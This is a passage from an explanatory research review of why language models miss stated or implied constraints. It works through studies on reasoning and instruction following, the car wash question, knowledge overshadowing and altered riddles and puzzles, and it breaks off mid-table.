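A model that reasons first has a chance to notice that its usual recipe contains eggs. But reasoning also adds text, and the model may focus on other matters, such as how to make the cake rise. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared models' direct answers with their answers after step-by-step reasoning. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models met fewer constraints when they reasoned. All of them did worse on ComplexBench, a test whose constraints depend on one another.

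The researchers reviewed more than 1,500 examples and found that reasoning helped with tasks such as producing valid JSON, a structured data format, or using a rare letter six times. Reasoning hurt when the model planned the content but neglected a simple rule, or when it added something helpful that broke a rule. For instance, some responses included an English translation even though the user had asked for a response only in another language.

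They also measured the models' attention to the constraints. For each token of the answer, they averaged the attention weights on the part of the prompt that stated the constraints. The average was usually lower after reasoning, and the drop was larger when reasoning had lowered compliance.

This is consistent with the model losing track of the rule, but it doesn't show that lower attention caused the failures. Reasoning adds text, which tends to reduce the share of attention left for the prompt anyway. The measure also leaves out attention to any restatement of the rule within the reasoning. Rana found almost no difference in attention to the banned word between prompts where Qwen2.5-7B followed the ban and prompts where it didn't.

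Li and colleagues tried four remedies. They gave models corrected examples of earlier failures, had them review and revise their answers, let them decide whether a request needed reasoning, or trained a separate classifier to decide for them. The table shows the share of IFEval constraints that five of the models met.

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | Examples | Review | Model decides | Classifier decides |
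|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | 87.4% | 87.6% | 81.9% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 44.5% | 84.3% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 36.8% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 63.4% | 74.3% | 59.7% | 68.8% |

The classifier gave the most consistent gains across the two tests, but mostly by reversing losses caused by reasoning. Four of these five models still did slightly worse with it than when they answered directly. Review often helped on IFEval but made most models worse on ComplexBench. Models that could select when to reason often did so when it didn't help.

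In 2026, by contrast, Xu and colleagues found that reasoning clearly improved compliance. One difference is that their models had been trained to reason, while most of the 2025 results come from asking ordinary models to do so. In the 2025 study, too, compliance fell much less in models with built-in reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, met 90.6% of IFEval constraints without its built-in reasoning and 90.2% with it.

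The effect of reasoning also depends on the type of rule. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval with built-in reasoning on and off. Reasoning lowered the task-level pass rate by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10% to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Compliance rose by 5.3 points for rules that require counting or coordination across the response, such as a word limit, and fell by 8.5 points for rules that a single slip can break, such as a ban on commas or an exact closing phrase.

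Much of that fall came from changes in answer length. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the fall was only about 2 points. Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so a difference between the groups is unsurprising. But the same split then appeared in all four models of another family, Hunyuan, three of which did better overall with reasoning.

Many of the rules in Xu and colleagues' benchmark, such as putting a keyword at an exact position or keeping the length within a range, resemble the rules that reasoning helped with. This similarity and the built-in reasoning could together explain the conflict with the 2025 results. Neither study varied the two separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

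The IFEval rule type closest to the egg rule is a ban on certain words, and reasoning had no consistent effect on how well Qwen3 models followed it. Some evidence suggests that reasoning helps when a rule goes against habit. In *Don't Say It!*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b passed about 90% of the time with reasoning and 72.2% without it. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), which tests instructions that contradict what models learned in training, also found that Qwen3 models did better with reasoning. But reasoning made Qwen3 models worse at replying in a requested language, which is one of the few IFEval rules that can define a request.

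Reasoning about a rule doesn't guarantee that the answer will follow it. Senthil Kumar used a program to score how relevant each model's reasoning was to the rule. For rules about counting and coordination, the correlation between this score and compliance was only 0.02. A model's reasoning could therefore include the rule that the cake must not contain eggs, and its recipe could still list them.

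### Checking the answer against a list

A more structured approach is to check the finished answer one constraint at a time. Ferraz and colleagues' 2024 method, DeCRIM, short for "decompose, critique and refine", does this in four steps. With the cake request, it would work as follows:

1. **Initial response.** The model writes a recipe, which contains four eggs.
2. **Decompose.** The model lists the constraints in the request: a recipe, for a cake, fit for a birthday, without eggs.
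3. **Critique.** A critic, which can be the same model or another one, compares the recipe with each item and reports that it contains eggs.
4. **Refine.** The model receives the request, the first recipe and the criticism, and writes a new version with yoghurt in place of the eggs.

The last two steps repeat until the critic finds no more faults or the process reaches a limit, which was ten rounds in the experiments. Ferraz and colleagues tested the method with Mistral 7B on IFEval and on RealInstruct, their own set of 302 requests from real users. Only 6.3% of the constraints in RealInstruct match any of IFEval's rule types, so it is better evidence about what people ask for. These are the task-level pass rates:

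| Source of the list | Critic | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | None | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| Mistral | Mistral | 75.2% | 60.1% |
| Mistral | Mistral with extra training | 80.5% | 60.8% |
| Correct list | Mistral | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Correct list | Mistral with extra training | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| Correct list | Best available | 93.7% | 80.4% |

When Mistral wrote the list and checked its own work, the method brought no improvement. A correct list helped a little, and a better critic helped much more. The 93.7% is probably too high, because GPT-4-Turbo was both the critic and the judge that graded the final answers. The 80.4% on IFEval is also an upper limit, since the critic there was the test's own checking program. On IFEval, another LLM judge rated the revised answers worse overall more often than it rated them better.

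Mistral 7B is old and weak, but newer models have a similar difficulty. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from fields such as law and mathematics, each with about ten checklist items. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by only 1.8 points, to 31.3%, in up to five rounds of unaided revision. But most of the large models scored above 90% when they were told which items their answers had failed. Part of that gain is to be expected, because the checklist items can reveal what a correct answer contains. Vasileva tested three still newer models, and self-correction helped two of them.

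*Light-IF* (2025) describes "lazy reasoning" in current models when they face complex constraints. It trains models to use their reasoning to preview the constraints before they write and to check the answer afterwards. The trained models did better on several tests of instruction following.

All these methods can repair the cake only if the egg rule gets onto the list. The chance of a successful repair is

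P(repair) = P(listed) × P(noticed, if listed) × P(fixed, if noticed).

Suppose the model lists the egg rule 70% of the time, the critic detects the eggs in 90% of those cases, and the revision removes them in 95% of the cases where they were detected. The process repairs about 60% of the faulty recipes. Even a perfect critic and a perfect revision would repair only 70%, because in the other cases the list omits the egg rule and the recipe violates nothing on it.

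Listing the constraints is fairly easy when the request says "no eggs". It is harder when the host mentioned the guest's diet in an earlier message, or when the constraint follows only from the purpose of the request. RealInstruct doesn't test whether a model picks up constraints from earlier messages, because it keeps only the opening message of each conversation. If the host's latest message just asks for a birthday cake and the model lists the constraints in that message alone, the list will be "a recipe, for a cake, fit for a birthday", and the vanilla sponge with four eggs will pass every check.

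## When a conspicuous detail outweighs the requirement

In early 2026, a question about a car wash became the best-known example of a constraint that goes unstated because it follows from the purpose of the request. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 or 100 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car must be at the car wash, but many models told them to walk.

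This answer meets the deletion test for an omission failure, since walking would be good advice for someone going 50 metres for almost any other reason. The short distance is conspicuous and usually settles such a question, but here the right answer depends on a requirement that isn't in the text. *Salience* is how strongly a part of the prompt influences the response, whether or not it should.

The question began in February 2026 as a Mastodon post by a user who had tried it on four chatbots and got "walk" from all of them. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) then made each model choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 42 of the 53 chose "walk". Over ten runs, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question online, 71.5% chose "drive", a rate only seven models beat. Some of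 these people may have answered without reading carefully.

A model's answer alone doesn't show whether the constraint had any effect. Perplexity's Sonar first answered "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. In ten further runs, it gave the same argument but answered "walk" each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still answered "walk".

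### Measuring the pull of a short distance

To find out which words produced the wrong answer, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly seven open models leaned towards each option. Their score is the difference in log-probability, or *log-odds*:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A positive score means that the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive", and at 2.2 the probability is about nine times as high. The researchers put "Final:" at the start of the reply and read off the probabilities of the two answers. Because the model generated no text, the scores are exactly repeatable, but the model could not reason before answering.

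When the car wash was 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question, and their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six. But in Wunderlich's test, where models had to give a reason, GPT-OSS-120B chose "drive" in only one of ten runs. The score therefore does not reliably predict what a model will write.

Li and colleagues then altered either the distance or the goal and recorded how much the score changed. They replaced the words with a blank, something vaguer, or something contrary, such as 100 km for the distance or buying a coffee for the goal. The first version of their paper reports that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. That range matches the results for the contrary wording, which compares a thousandfold change in distance with a change of errand. With blanks, the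 ratio ran from 1.3 to 37. With the vaguer wording, the goal had more influence than the distance on GPT-OSS-120B's score. The revised paper treats the ratios only as a rough ranking.

### Gating and shifting

Varying the distance gives clearer evidence. The researchers asked the question at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 km, and asked the same thing about a trip to a coffee shop. The coffee shop is the control, because whether it's sensible to walk or drive there depends on the distance.

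A constraint *gates* a decision if it fixes the answer whatever else the prompt contains. The car has to be at the car wash whether that is 10 metres away or 10 km. A constraint only *shifts* a decision if it adds weight to one side, which a strong enough cue on the other side can outweigh. In this invented example, the shift is −3:

| Distance | Coffee shop | Car wash, if the constraint shifts the score | Car wash, if the constraint gates the decision |
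|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | +6, walk | +3, walk | drive |
| 100 m | +4, walk | +1, walk | drive |
| 1 km | +1, walk | −2, drive | drive |
| 10 km | −5, drive | −8, drive | drive |

A shift of −3 divides the odds of "walk" by about 20. At 10 metres those odds start at about 400 to 1, so they fall to about 20 to 1 and "walk" is still the more likely answer. At 1 km the model gives the right answer, so a tester who tried only that distance would think it had understood the problem.

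The real models behaved much more like the shifting column. As the distance grew, each model's car wash score fell in much the same way as its coffee shop score, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97, but it was lower on average. Four of the seven show the pattern:

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average shift | First tested distance at which it favoured driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
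| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly even at 10 metres, but the constraint shifted its score no more than it shifted the score of Qwen3.5-27B, which answered incorrectly. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded because it started with only a slight preference for walking. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lets the constraint override other considerations.

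A large enough shift can also produce the same answers as a gate. In another test, the researchers varied the price charged by a cheap business that couldn't provide the service the user needed. Five of six models rejected it at every price, but their scores still moved with the price, so a more tempting offer might change their answers.

If someone asks for a traditional sponge cake with no eggs, every ingredient should be egg-free, even if the traditional recipe uses eggs. In Rana's experiments, models told not to use a word broke the ban more often when that word was a more likely answer. This suggests that a stated prohibition may only change the probability of a banned answer without ruling it out.

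### The same request without the requirement

The car wash is one example, so Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts in which a short distance, a quick method, a low price or a fitting name usually competes with an unstated requirement. In one prompt, the user wants the quickest way to get a 500-pound safe upstairs and asks whether to carry it or hire movers. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times.

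The first version of the paper stresses that no model got more than 75% of the prompts right on all ten tries. That figure includes prompts with no hidden requirement. On the prompts that had one, 84.2% of individual replies were right. The rate was lowest, at 61.5%, when something had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question.

Accuracy also fell as the cue got stronger. In 19 scenarios that the researchers wrote in three versions, accuracy was 84.3% with a weak cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 70.0% with a strong one. This comes close to measuring salience directly, but weakening the cue can also add a separate reason to choose the right answer. In the weak version of one car wash prompt, for example, the car wash is two miles away, which is itself a good reason to drive.

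A model could also do well on these prompts by always choosing the more laborious option. To check for this, the researchers removed the requirement, for instance by having the user collect a gift card from the car wash. Twelve of the 14 models did worse on these versions. But the new versions often changed much more than the requirement, so the researchers built 100 tighter pairs, called CORE-100, that differ by only a few words. They tested ten models on them in July 2026, counting an answer as right if it matched the choice of human raters. Five of the models scored as follows:

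| Model | Requirement implied | Requirement stated | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 99.0% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 100% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 100% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 97.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 96.7% | 60.6% |

The best models almost never missed the requirement, but in 12% to 18% of replies they acted as if it applied when it didn't. This is usually the less harmful mistake. A person who drives 100 metres to collect a gift card loses little, and guests who can eat eggs can still enjoy an egg-free cake. But a model's success on prompts with a hidden requirement overstates how well it can tell when one applies.

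When the requirement was stated, all ten models reached at least 95% accuracy. Adding a control clause of similar length and form changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points, so the gains came from the content of the requirement rather than the extra words. The host's egg rule is also stated, so a conspicuous detail is a less likely reason for a current model to drop it. But the test prompts offer only two options, while a recipe gives the model many more chances to return to its usual ingredients.

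### Impossible tasks with many numbers

Models scored much lower on the test in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026). Its 1,145 prompts ask for help with impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres under water, preventing yesterday's rain or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each includes numbers that invite a calculation. To pass, a reply must point out the problem and not offer a plan that ignores it. The table gives results for six of the 12 models, including the share of replies that noticed the problem but carried out the task anyway.

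| Model | Passed | Noticed but complied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 14.4% of these prompts, although it got 99.3% of the implied requirements right in CORE-100. The way Wu and colleagues chose their prompts probably explains much of the gap. They rewrote the prompts repeatedly and kept ones that a strong reasoning model had failed, and they warn that the scores don't measure how often such failures happen in everyday use. The task also differs from the car wash question, where one of the two options is right, because here the model has to tell the user that the whole plan won't work.

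In all four categories of impossible task, models passed less often when the prompt contained more numbers. The researchers conclude that more densely packed distracting details make the failure worse. But the prompts with more numbers also described different scenarios, which may have been harder for other reasons. Deleting numbers from the same prompt would be a better test.

If a model recognises the problem but complies anyway, the user can end up with a useless plan, even if the reply includes a warning. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86% of the time after recognising the problem, but this figure excludes cases where it recognised the problem and refused. Including them lowers the figure to about 56%.

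They also argue that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. They took cases in which four models had mentioned the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the original task. Over 90% of the new replies were right. This is unsurprising, because the first replies had already indicated that something was wrong. It doesn't show whether the models had the relevant knowledge in cases where they never mentioned the problem.

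### Stating the task before answering

If the missing requirement follows from the goal, having the model write out the goal might bring the requirement into the text. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a framework called STAR, for situation, task, action and result. The model had to fill in all four before it gave its advice on the car wash. Each version of the prompt had 20 trials:

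| Added to the question | Advised driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| An expert role | 0 of 20 |
| The role, and facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| The role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| The role, STAR and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

The facts included that the car was parked in the user's driveway, but on their own they helped much less than the framework did. In all 17 successes with the role and STAR alone, the model described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task as getting the person there. This description works rather like the reminders in Mittal's experiments, except that the model writes it, so it helps only if it is correct.

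A result of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of about 62% to 97%. The gap between 17 and 6 is too large to put down to chance. Chance could explain the gaps between 17, 19 and 20, which Jo credits to the user facts and the further background.

The benefit largely disappeared when the framework was part of a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) added the same four steps to the more than 60 lines of standing instructions for InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. With the original ten-line prompt, it was right in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a follow-up run. There was no trial without the framework, so it's unclear how much the framework contributed to that perfect score.

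Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one informal test, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by advising the user to drive. The main trials fit this account less well. If the model had only reasoned too late, its replies should still have mentioned the requirement, but none of the 20 did with the first profile and only seven did with the second. The long prompt also told the model to act as a job candidate and to keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words, and either instruction could have suppressed the reasoning. Removing the instructions one at a time would show which of them caused the failures.

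Asking for the prerequisites can also make a model too cautious. *The Model Says Walk* reports that a prompt to list the necessary conditions before answering raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score on the 500 prompts by 6.6 points. But its score fell by 9.9 points where a requirement applied and rose by 29.8 where the researchers had removed it. The researchers also tested three such prompts on four models, using the tighter pairs, and only one of the 12 combinations reliably helped a model distinguish the two cases. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) found that such prompts work by getting models to mention prerequisites, which improves answers when a requirement applies and produces false alarms when it doesn't. Jo's experiments had no version in which walking was right, so they couldn't detect these false alarms.

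### Newer models and a famous question

By May 2026, the strongest models often passed, depending on their settings. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks (2026) ran the question once in each of 51 consumer chatbot configurations, and 21 failed outright. GPT-5.5 failed with reasoning off and passed with it on, while GPT-5.4 failed both ways. Claude Opus 4.7 passed in a mode that lets it choose how much to reason. With reasoning off, four GPT models gave the same wrong answer word for word, so counting them as four separate failures would be misleading. The July results for CORE-100 are the most recent here, and developers have released stronger models since.

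The question's fame makes later successes hard to interpret. In one Opper poll, Sonar Pro chose the car and cited "the AI car wash test" in its explanation. Horrocks acknowledges that Claude's good results could come from better judgment or from exposure to the question. Exposure can't explain all the early successes, because the five models that were right every time in Wunderlich's test were already on the market when the question spread.

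Because the solution is now widely available online, a right answer to the famous wording shows little about whether a model can work out an unstated requirement. A wrong answer still shows that a model can miss the requirement despite the published solution. Wrong answers were still common in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an undated poll of models in which 36 of 49 votes were for walking.

New questions of the same kind are better evidence. CORE-100 has 16 questions in which something has to be at the destination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all of them correctly on every try, while GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time. The paired versions also show when a model has merely learned to answer "drive" whenever a prompt mentions a car wash.

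## When a familiar question is answered in place of the one asked

A request for an egg-free birthday cake differs by only a few words from a far more common request for a birthday cake, which usually contains eggs. If those few words have too little influence, the model writes the usual recipe. The request states the deciding requirement, which was missing from the car wash question, but the rest of the wording points to a familiar answer.

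People make this mistake too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. This is called a *semantic illusion*, and Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) apply the term to language models in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They ask a model the same question in different words, and if it gets any version right, they conclude that it had the knowledge but applied it inconsistently. About ten rewordings give a stable result.

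### Common and rare associations

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how a common association can displace a rarer one, an effect they call *knowledge overshadowing*. In their opening example, a model completes "A famous singer in North Korea is" with Kim Jong Un, the country's leader.

They divide such a prompt into a shared part, which also occurs in more common prompts, and a distinct part. Here "singer" is the distinct part and the other six words are shared. Their measure of overshadowing is

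R = p(common answer | rare prompt) / p(common answer | common prompt).

If a model names Kim Jong Un in 80% of its replies about a famous leader and 40% of its replies about a famous singer, R is 0.5. If the word "singer" made no difference, R would be 1.

Two ratios describe how strong the common association is:

P = m / n

L = (length of shared part + length of distinct part) / length of distinct part

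Here m and n are the numbers of common and rare statements in the training data. For the singer prompt, L = (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. If the prompt asked for a "singer and recording artist", L would fall to (6 + 4) / 4 = 2.5.

To control these ratios exactly, the researchers trained models from scratch on statements made of random tokens. With P = 5, for example, five statements with the same shared part led to one answer and a sixth led to another. They varied P from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100, and the model's size S from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each:

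R = α log(P / P_c), R = β log(L / L_c), R = γ log(S / S_c).

The remaining letters are constants. Under this law, each doubling of the number of common statements per rare one raises the error rate by the same amount, so going from 5 to 10 raises it as much as going from 50 to 100. Lengthening "singer" to "singer and recording artist" would lower R by β log(7 / 2.5). The law can hold only over a limited range, since it gives negative rates when P is small enough and rates above 100% when P is large enough. Within the tested range, its predicted error rates had an average relative error of 8.0% for existing models that the researchers had trained further on invented facts.

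These experiments test whether a model recalls a rare association from its training data. The law may not apply to recipes, because a model can follow "no eggs" without ever having seen that exact request. If it did apply, a host could reduce the risk by describing the egg problem at greater length, which lowers L.

Ordinary prompts are also harder to control. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat in a sealed box has an even chance of being alive. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in the box a 0% chance of being alive, but it answered 50% when given a longer version of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra text around the word "dead". The longer prompt also described more of the original experiment, which may have made the experiment easier to recognise.

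The evidence on popularity in real training data is thin. The researchers examined OLMo, a model whose training text is public, but they give five examples in which it dropped the rarer condition, which is too few to test a law. When asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Albert Einstein. Hao and colleagues also found that models favour famous names, but *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports the opposite for choices between two scientists, where errors were rarer when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. The two findings may be compatible, because P measures how often a particular question and answer occur together, not how famous a scientist is.

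### What happens inside the model

*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tracked overshadowing during training, using similar random-token data and models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. R often approached 100% early in training and later fell to zero. At first, common statements account for most of the model's errors, so training mainly reduces those errors. Once the model has learned the common statements, rare ones make up more of the remaining error, and training begins to correct them too.

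Larger models started to overshadow sooner but recovered faster. Whether larger models overshadow more may therefore depend on how long training lasts. Huang and colleagues suggest that commercial-scale models never fully recover because their training data is so large and varied that rare statements don't get enough attention.

The researchers also looked for the *circuit* responsible, the small set of internal connections that most affects which of the two answers the model gives. They compared the model's activity on a rare prompt and on its common counterpart, scored each connection by its effect on the answer, and discarded the weak ones. Each prompt had five tokens, one of them distinct. When overshadowing faded, *attention heads* (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) that gave the distinct token more than 20% of their attention appeared in the circuit. When overshadowing grew,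 some of these heads disappeared. In one model, such a head in layer 5 passed its information to the next component, and the correct answer overtook the common one at that layer.

In a further test, a 410-million-parameter model gave the common answer, but gave the correct one after the researchers removed the connections outside its circuit. They had chosen how many connections to keep so as to favour the correct answer, so this is not yet a practical fix. The result does show that the model had retained usable information about the neglected word.

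### Amplifying the neglected words

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called CoDA, which changes how the model picks each token and needs no further training. It hides one part of the prompt at a time to find words whose removal barely affects the model's predictions. It then runs the model on the full prompt X and on the prompt X′ with those words hidden, and scores each plausible next token y by

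score(y) = log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′).

The subtraction removes whatever the model would have written anyway. With invented figures for a cake recipe, it works like this:

| Next ingredient | Full request | "Without eggs" hidden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Yoghurt | 10% | 2% | 5 |

Ordinary decoding would most often choose eggs. CoDA chooses yoghurt, because the egg rule made yoghurt five times as likely.

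The closest test to this case is MemoTrap, which includes requests to end a well-known proverb with an unusual word, such as "thoughts" for "Actions speak louder than". Llama-2-7B-chat gave the requested word 28.8% of the time with ordinary decoding, 30.1% with step-by-step reasoning and 41.9% with CoDA. That is a substantial gain, but the model still failed more than half the time. CoDA also requires the model's probabilities, which users of a commercial chatbot usually can't access, and an extra run for every part of the prompt it hides.

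### Well-known problems with one condition changed

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested models on 164 altered versions of familiar problems. For the 84 maths problems, one model proposed new conditions that changed the answer, another filtered out faulty versions, and a person checked the rest. The other 80 were variations on ten classic puzzles, often with a change that made the solution trivial. One puzzle asks which of 12 coins is heavier, after stating that they are all identical. Models answered each puzzle 16 times, with these shares correct:

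| Model | Without built-in reasoning | With built-in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

A model can get an altered problem wrong without reverting to the familiar one. To measure how often models reverted, the researchers compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. The *contamination ratio* is the share of paragraphs that more closely resembled the original solution. Accuracy changed little up to a ratio of about 40% and fell sharply above it. When the reasoning led to a wrong answer, the ratio tended to rise as the text went on.

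Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which models drifted back:

- **Interpretation overload.** The model considers several readings of a plain condition and settles on one that restores the familiar problem. Fibonacci's puzzle asks how fast a pair of rabbits multiplies. When the altered version called the pair "permanently infertile", a model took this to mean temporarily infertile and calculated the usual growth.
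- **Input distrust.** The model decides that the condition must be a typing or translation error. One prompt stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, referring to a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and a model dismissed the statement as a typo.
- **Partial instruction attention.** The model follows some of the conditions, usually the later or more conspicuous ones, and neglects the others.

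In the first two cases, the model identified the condition and then gave a reason to disregard it. This seems to be common. An LLM judge found that Qwen3-32B's early reasoning reflected the altered conditions in 96% of puzzle responses, but only 37% of the answers were correct.

The maths results are less reliable than the puzzle results because some of the answer keys are wrong, so a model that reasoned correctly would lose marks on those questions. In one printed example, the task is to find all solutions of (x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2, and the key includes x = −1, which makes the denominator zero. In another, the key gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value of an expression that can equal 1/84.

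Cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on altered competition problems from 29.6% to 51.5% but lowered its accuracy on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models did better. On 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, o3 answered 59.7% correctly and GPT-4o 29.5%. But these are different models, so reasoning is only one possible cause of the gap. In most of their comparisons, Jang and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model. Telling five small open models not to make assumptions or use outside knowledge raised their accuracy by 5 to 10 points.

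*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) provides better evidence that familiarity itself causes the errors. Its prompts word a trivial question to resemble a famous paradox. The models often began their reasoning by naming the paradox, then applied its complicated solution. When the researchers added more irrelevant details, o3 became more accurate, apparently because the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise. Irrelevant details would normally make a question harder, so this result is difficult to explain unless recognising the paradox was causing errors.

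Several models tested in 2026 still answered the familiar question instead of the one asked. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing one, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a variant in which switching is wrong, and several models still recommended switching. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, reports that models overlooked changes to famous passages and gave the familiar interpretation.

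The same error can have serious consequences in medicine. *MedEinst* (2026) changes key evidence in a patient's case so that the usual diagnosis no longer fits. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave the usual diagnosis 60.9% of the time, more often than some less capable models. The study found no meaningful link between a model's size and its ability to avoid this error.

### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) compared models with people. The researchers collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the changed version he rides out on Monday, as expected after a one-night stay.

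Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 adults answered six questions each. The researchers accepted any answer that made logical sense, including the horse's name where it still fitted.

| | Real riddles | Plain versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

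Models and people tend to err in opposite directions. In 90.8% of their errors on plain versions of riddles, the models had looked for a trick that wasn't there, while people had taken the question too literally in 57.6% of their errors on real riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both, but the models answered without extended reasoning, so the results don't show how they would do with it.

Memorization explains part of the pattern. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to answer the plain version correctly.

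The comparison with people is less direct because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. The remaining participants had no memorised answer, while the models had often seen the riddles in training. The results therefore don't show that people who already know a riddle would notice the change, and the Moses question suggests that many wouldn't.

### A reasonable guess or an oversight

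A model might have a good excuse for giving the familiar answer. If someone types a famous riddle with one word changed, they may have misremembered it, and a helpful person might answer the riddle they meant. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) sets out the standard way to weigh such a guess, which follows Bayes' rule:

P(meaning | words) ∝ P(words | meaning) × P(meaning).

Suppose that for every person who wants the plain version of a riddle, 1,000 want the famous one. If one in 100 of those 1,000 types the plain version by mistake, there are ten mistaken requests for each intended one, and the familiar answer is the better guess. If only one in 10,000 makes that mistake, the odds reverse, and the person probably means what they wrote.

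The excuse therefore depends on how likely the slip is. Someone could easily write "Monday" for "Sunday", but nobody writes by accident that a puzzle is not the Tower of Hanoi or that a guest can't eat eggs. A model that considered how likely a slip was would leave the eggs out of the cake, however common recipes with eggs are.

Fascendini and colleagues consider a related objection, that looking for a trick is sensible because nearly all questions that sound like riddles have one. They reply that, whatever this behavior is called, the models still fail to check whether this question needs a trick. This is a fair criticism of the answers, but it doesn't show whether the models noticed the change. The researchers' memory test can't show this either, because a better-known riddle would strengthen both an automatic response and a reasoned guess.

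Rewording the question, as Kim and colleagues do, shows whether the model knows the right answer, but not why it failed to give it the first time. To separate a guess from an oversight, an experiment has to make the slip less likely without pointing to the changed words. Each altered question could appear in three versions:

| Added to the altered question | If the model is guessing at a slip | If it has overlooked the change |
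|---|---|---|
| A neutral sentence | Familiar answer | Familiar answer |
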